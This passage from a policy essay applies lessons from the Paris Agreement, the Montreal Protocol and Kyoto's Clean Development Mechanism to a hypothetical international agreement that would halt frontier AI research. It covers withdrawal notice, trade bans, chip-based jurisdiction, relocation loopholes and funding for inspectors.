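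A month later the United States also gave notice that it would leave the 1992 climate convention. That exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), so the country is still a party for now. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, and Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes that leaving the convention counts as leaving the treaties under it. A future president would therefore have to rejoin the convention before rejoining Paris, and American lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote. At the Antalya conference in November 2026, American lawmakers promised that their country would return to Paris "with humility", as Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*. The Democrats had just won the congressional elections,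 but the president decides whether to rejoin.

Letting a government choose its own pledge evidently does not keep it in an agreement if it objects to the agreement itself. Most other countries stayed in the Paris Agreement because their own emission cuts still do some good without the United States. In an AI agreement between rivals, if one side left, the other would probably stop restraining itself within weeks.

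A notice period gives some protection. Suppose an agreement required developers to stop at a time horizon of 100 hours, and a government gave a year's notice when its best models were at 27 hours. They would reach 100 hours about seven months later, while the government was still a party. Its developers would have to stop for the remaining five months but could then start again. To prevent this, the agreement could make any duty to stop that begins during the notice period outlast the withdrawal. A determined government could break that promise too, but it would be openly violating the agreement instead of using an exit the agreement provides.

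### Trade measures against outsiders

The Montreal Protocol discouraged states from staying outside it by restricting trade with them. From 1990 its parties banned imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from states that had not joined, and from 1993 they also banned exports to those states. They also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A state that had not joined could avoid these measures by proving that it followed the same limits as the parties. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

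The trade limits helped, because a company that exported refrigerators would lose customers if its government stayed out of the treaty. But affordable substitutes and payments to developing countries also helped. Few companies made the chemicals, which were a small part of any economy. A ban on trade in everything made with fossil fuels would have covered most world trade.

The European Union has tried a narrower measure for carbon, a border charge that makes importers pay for the emissions from making certain goods, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. The charge applies to goods imported since January 2026, and importers start buying the certificates for them in February 2027. The charge is based on the price that European producers pay for emissions, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges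 or subsidies to domestic producers lowered leakage by about nine percentage points.

China and India object that the charge treats a poor country's steel like a rich country's, although the Paris Agreement lets each state decide how much to do. The European Union replies that the charge applies to products, not governments. Both descriptions are accurate, and the charge reduces the freedom that Paris gave exporting countries. Aichele and Felbermayr warned that such measures "always have the air of green protectionism" and could provoke retaliation. Exporters can also pay less without cutting emissions by sending their cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

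For AI, a ban would make more sense than a charge, because no import duty can compensate for a system that escapes human control in the way that a charge on steel can compensate for the carbon emitted in making it. Parties could ban companies from selling or hosting any model whose developer had not admitted inspectors. That would pressure developers who need American, European or Chinese customers. It would do little about a government laboratory, or about a company that kept its best system for internal research, the main use a research automation trigger is meant to catch.

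Withholding chips would be more effective, because the supply is even more concentrated than it was for ozone-depleting chemicals. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest patterns. If those suppliers' governments joined, they could deny an outsider the chips it needs to build a frontier data centre. The threat would deter China less, because it already faces American restrictions and is building its own chip industry in response.

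Trade bans on non-parties also don't affect parties with lighter duties. Montreal's developing members could keep buying the chemicals during their extra years, as the drafters intended. If an AI agreement gave every member access to chips but exempted some from the limit, the exempt members would be the best places to move dangerous research. Suppliers should therefore sell chips only to data centres that accept inspection and the common limit, whatever the host state's category.

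### How AI research could move

An exempt state could attract research in four ways, and the quickest is to rent out computers. Building a large data centre usually takes more than a year, but a company can rent space in an existing one within days if the owner has chips to spare.

A company could also set up a subsidiary in the exempt state, give it a copy of the latest model and have it continue the research from there. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fills a terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can send in about 13 minutes. The parent company could obey the limit at home and later bring back whatever the subsidiary had learned about training better models.

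Staff could leave and start a company outside their home state's authority. Such moves are slower because people have families and need visas, and investors may hesitate to fund a company created to avoid a safety rule. But if AI systems do most of the research, a developer needs to move only the model and a few people to direct it.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, any group with enough chips can run it, train it further or use it to automate research without anyone having to relocate. Inspecting the company afterwards doesn't help, because it no longer controls the copies. An agreement should therefore forbid publication at a lower capability level than the one at which developers must stop. If developers must stop at 100 hours and others can improve a published model by two doublings, publication would have to end at 25 hours.

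A steelmaker that moves saves some money on each tonne, but an AI developer that moves could overtake everyone who obeyed the rule. Suppose a developer stops when its models reach a time horizon of 100 hours, takes three months to move and then continues at METR's doubling rate. A year after the halt began, its models would have a time horizon of about 570 hours, while those of the developers who stayed would still be at 100.

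### Following the territory, the company or the chips

How much of this an agreement can prevent depends on whether the trigger applies to work inside a state's borders, to companies based in or controlled from that state, or to large groups of chips wherever they are. The table assumes that the work moves to an exempt state and that the other states enforce their rules properly.

| What happens | Rule follows territory | Rule follows the company | Rule follows the chips |
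|---|---|---|---|
| A company rents a data centre abroad | Escapes | Covered | Covered |
| A company moves research to a subsidiary | Escapes | Covered while the parent keeps control | Covered |
| Staff leave and found a new company | Escapes | Escapes | Covered |
| A local group builds on published weights | Escapes | Escapes | Covered if it uses enough chips |
| A company uses smuggled or locally made chips | Escapes | Covered, if inspectors learn of it | Escapes |

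The most familiar approach is to apply rules by territory, as Kyoto did when counting emissions. Host governments like it because no foreign state tells their companies what to do, but it fails in every row of the table. A rule that follows the company handles the most likely moves, which are those by established developers with offices, bank accounts and customers at home. The United States already applies some of its export rules abroad, including to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A company could respond by selling the project to a friendly investor in the exempt state, so the rule should also cover any project that uses a model, staff or money from the original developer.

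A rule that applies to chips wherever they go also covers people whom no participating state controls. Chipmakers could record each buyer, and sales contracts could require inspections for as long as the chip is in use, even after resale. But the host government would have to let inspectors in. If it refused, suppliers could stop new deliveries, repairs and software updates, though the chips already there would keep working for years.

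The company and chip rules have different gaps, so drafters should use both. A group would then escape only if it had no tie to a participating state and had enough chips from outside the registered supply. China could eventually meet both conditions if it stayed out of the treaty, which is another reason to require its ratification. Few other states could do so soon.

The chip rule will also weaken over time unless inspectors keep lowering its threshold. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 9,000 chips today will need 1,000 in two years. Smaller data centres are easier to hide, and inspectors would have far more of them to visit.

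## Offering support in exchange for acceptance

Trade restrictions punish states for staying out of an agreement, but governments also need to reward states for joining, especially those that must let inspectors into their data centres. The ozone and climate treaties both offered money and technology as rewards. The ozone treaty covered a narrow set of costs, while the climate treaties promised far more money for vaguer purposes and have had more trouble delivering it.

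### Two promises to pay

The United Nations climate convention requires the Annex II states, the richer industrialised ones, to pay the "agreed full costs" of developing countries' reporting and the "agreed full incremental costs" of their other measures under the convention. An incremental cost is the extra cost of doing something in the required way. If a coal plant costs $500 million and a cleaner plant of the same size costs $600 million, the incremental cost is $100 million. Annex II states must also take "all practicable steps" to promote and finance technology transfers.

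The convention sets no total for support and gives no donor a fixed share, yet it makes developing countries' performance depend on the support they receive. That protects a poor state from having to do work it can't afford. But nobody is responsible for deciding how much support is enough, so a government can always blame a missed commitment on a lack of money.

The Montreal Protocol has a similar clause, under which developing states' compliance "will depend upon" financial cooperation, according to the Ozone Secretariat's text. But a state that can't comply for lack of money has to notify the secretariat, and the other parties decide what to do. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* also requires the protocol's Multilateral Fund to help "meet all agreed incremental costs" of compliance. Industrialised states contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. Donors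 and recipients have balanced representation on the committee that oversees spending. If the parties can't reach consensus on the budget, they need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group, so neither group can outvote the other.

### What the ozone fund paid for

Eligible costs include converting factories, buying patents, retraining staff and closing plants early, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*. The committee must look for the most cost-effective option and account for any savings. It covers higher running costs only for a transition period.

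Suppose a refrigerator factory spends $1 million on new equipment and $100,000 on patents and training. Its new chemical costs $150,000 more each year, but the equipment saves $50,000 a year in electricity. With a two-year transition period, the fund would pay $1.3 million, and the owner would then pay the net extra cost of $100,000 a year.

By the end of 2025 the fund had approved about $4.5 billion and paid out $3.9 billion over 35 years, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Most of the money went to countries with large amounts of the chemicals, and countries that used only small amounts received about 8%. The $300 billion a year that governments promised in Baku for climate finance would exceed the fund's 35 years of payments in less than five days.

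The Ozone Secretariat reports that states have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Its *Kigali Amendment* (2026) says that almost all parties have met their first targets for hydrofluorocarbons. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) gives the fund much of the credit for the protocol's success. But IGSD was arguing for a larger budget for the fund, and affordable substitutes and trade limits also helped, so nobody can say exactly how much the fund achieved.

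The ozone fund's task was also easier than that of climate finance. An engineer can price a factory conversion, and a customs officer can check whether the old chemical is still arriving. Climate finance covers everything from solar farms to flood defences, and governments have never agreed on a single definition. The Center for Global Development's *Implementing Climate Finance Goals* (2026) still calls for clearer collective goals and stronger accountability. Eckstein's *Multilateral climate funds* (2026) reports that important donors are cutting their contributions and that Germany missed its commitment of €6 billion for 2025. The parties also failed to agree in Antalya on how to improve access to the money. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), Stiell expects them to take up the issue again in 2027.

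Even the ozone fund depends on what donors will pay. Experts estimated that it would need $1.23–1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was just under $1 billion, the largest ever, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. The leftover money suggests that slow spending is part of the problem, along with donors' reluctance.

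### Paying for cuts that would have happened anyway

Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) rewarded emission cuts at market prices instead of covering their costs. The developer of an Indian wind farm, for example, estimated how much carbon dioxide the farm would avoid by replacing other electricity. The Indian government approved the project, and a UN board registered it. Once an outside auditor confirmed that the farm was producing power, the UN issued one credit for each tonne avoided. A company in a country with a Kyoto target could buy the credit and emit another tonne itself.

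This exchange left world emissions unchanged only if the farm depended on the credits. To test this, the board compared the farm's expected rate of return with a benchmark. If the benchmark was 12%, a farm that would earn 10% without credits and 13% with them would qualify. The developer supplied the figures and had a reason to understate the return without credits.

In *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) estimated that at least 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power went to farms that would very likely have gone ahead anyway. In the working paper (2021), they examined 472 registered farms and looked for worse farms that developers had built without credits. For 265 of the registered farms, they found an unsubsidised farm from the same state and year that was smaller, less windy and further from a grid connection. For example, one registered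 farm in Gujarat had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts. Ten miles away, a developer had built a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits, in a less windy place and three miles further from the nearest substation.

A large farm may be harder to finance than a small one, so some of the 265 farms may have needed the credits. But the findings changed little when the economists lowered the registered farms' estimated output and raised their connection costs by up to 20%. Even if all 265 would have been smaller without credits, the board did no better than a lottery. If the whole CDM performed like Indian wind power, its credits would have raised world emissions by 6.1 billion tonnes. That is a large assumption, because the programme also covered very different projects.

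Some of those other projects were worse. According to Munnings, Leard and Bento, about a third of the credits issued in roughly the first decade went to factories for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a common refrigerant. The credits were worth so much more than the refrigerant that some Chinese factories ran extra hours to make more HFC-23 to destroy. Carbon Market Watch (2010), a campaign group, put the cost of destroying the gas in developing countries at $60 million a year for 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 20 cents a tonne. At an illustrative price of $10 a credit, buyers would have paid $3 billion.

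An AI agreement that paid states for giving up dangerous research could have the same problem. A government might start a frontier project, or announce one, to collect money for stopping it. To prevent this, an AI fund could compensate owners only for data centres that existed before negotiations began, much as the ozone rules let the committee set cut-off dates for compensating owners of closed plants. The agreement should also avoid credits, so that a state can't get permission to train a more dangerous model at home by paying for inspectors in Kenya.

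### What AI powers are offering

Many governments want help with AI more than rules for it. The United Nations invited all 193 member states to its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries.

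The Dialogue can't deliver that access itself. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) explain in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that it doesn't negotiate agreements and received no new money from the United Nations' regular budget. By the figures they cite, more than 150 countries have none of the data centres that companies use for AI work. They propose regional training centres, shared computing, datasets in more languages and a voluntary trust fund, but such a fund would depend on donors' goodwill even more than climate finance does.

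China's main diplomatic offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish. China presents it as a way to help countries build their own AI capability. Experts at a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw few clear commitments in it, and some thought China had helped other countries more by releasing models for anyone to download. Those releases are useful to a hospital or a university, but Chinese companies have begun to hold some models back for commercial reasons.

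The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. In July the State Department announced funding for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a system for tracking shipments through Panama's ports. According to Tanner and colleagues, many signatories want assurance of continued access to American frontier models, after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A government that fears losing access will give up little in return for it. A treaty could make a promise of access more valuable by allowing suppliers to cut off a member only after inspectors find a violation.

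Neither offer requires the recipient to accept limits on AI research. As long as the United States and China compete for partners, a state that dislikes one country's conditions can turn to the other. States would be much more likely to accept inspections in exchange for support if both countries made inspections a condition of it.

### Help with complying and help with catching up

The climate convention's drafters could treat almost any transfer of clean technology as progress. AI technology is different, because the same chips and models can run a health service or automate research. Nuclear technology posed the same problem earlier. Canada agreed in the 1950s to build India a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test.

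The table separates the two effects of the main offers leading states could make. The entries are judgements, since no government has tested these offers in a negotiation.

| Offer | Helps a state comply | Brings it closer to the milestone | Who would value it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and salaries for inspectors | Yes | No | States with small regulators |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Yes | Slightly, if developers train models on them | Most states |
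| Methods for keeping models under control | Yes | Sometimes, by making models more useful | States with their own developers |
| Monitored access to finished models | No | Slightly, unless users automate research or copy the model | States far from the frontier |
| Downloadable frontier models | No | Yes | States with developers behind the frontier |
| A small shared computing centre | No | Slightly | States far from the frontier |
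| Tens of thousands of advanced chips | No | Yes | China, India and the Gulf states |

The World Internet Conference recommends some of the safer offers, including shared platforms for safety testing and a common set of tools for national regulators. Inspectors would still have to keep some test tasks secret, because if a developer trained a model on all of them, the model's scores would no longer show what it could do on other tasks.

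Methods for keeping models under control are a poor bargaining tool, even though states would value them. If a state outside the agreement is building dangerous systems, withholding a method that would make them safer raises the risk for everyone. Leading states should share such methods freely, except those that would also make models much more capable.

When the support offered is computing power, the amount matters most. If 16 H100 chips need a week for 10²² FLOP, a university centre with 100 would take about 31 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, Stauffacher's lower threshold for binding duties. A centre with 10,000 would take 16 weeks. The smaller centre is therefore fairly safe to offer under his proposal. But it could reach MIRI's much stricter limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 16 weeks, so inspectors would have to watch how the university used the chips.

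Support can also shorten the warning that other states get before a member breaks the agreement. At METR's rate, a state whose best models are at 25 hours needs 7.2 months to reach a limit of 100 hours. If other states give it chips and models that bring it to 50 hours, it needs only 3.6 months, which halves their warning time.

An inspection fund on the ozone model would avoid this, and it could be fairly cheap. If 50 states each needed 20 inspectors, at $200,000 a year per inspector including equipment, the total would be $200 million a year. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If states paid in those proportions, the United States would owe $150 million, China $30 million and all other states together $20 million. The leading states would also give up little by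 granting recipients half the seats on the fund's committee, because the committee would control budgets and not the limit on research.

Drafters could borrow the ozone treaty's conditional clause for some duties. For example, a state could delay its detailed reports if the money for its inspectors failed to arrive. But the duty to stop dangerous research should never depend on support, or a late payment would release a state from it.

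### What a rival would accept

Offers of this kind would do little to persuade China. It can pay its own inspectors and write its own tests, and it already has strong models. An agreement's main benefit to China would be an American halt that it could verify. Letting Chinese experts see the evidence from American laboratories would therefore be worth more to China than any fund, and the United States would want the same access in China.

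China would also value advanced chips, but they would help its developers catch up. If extra chips cut China's lag from seven months to three before a common limit took effect, the United States would lose its lead four months sooner. American negotiators could reduce this problem by relaxing export controls only after both countries had stopped and inspectors could see how Chinese companies were using their existing chips. The new chips could then run permitted systems in factories and hospitals.

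Chinese negotiators might reasonably doubt that a later president would keep such a promise. The United States could start by letting Chinese companies rent chips in inspected data centres abroad, a practice it restricted further in November. Chinese companies would benefit at once, and the supplier could cut them off if inspectors found a violation. In return, China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, could guarantee exports of them. American industry needs them, and a steady supply would do much less than a shipment of chips to bring either country closer to the milestone.
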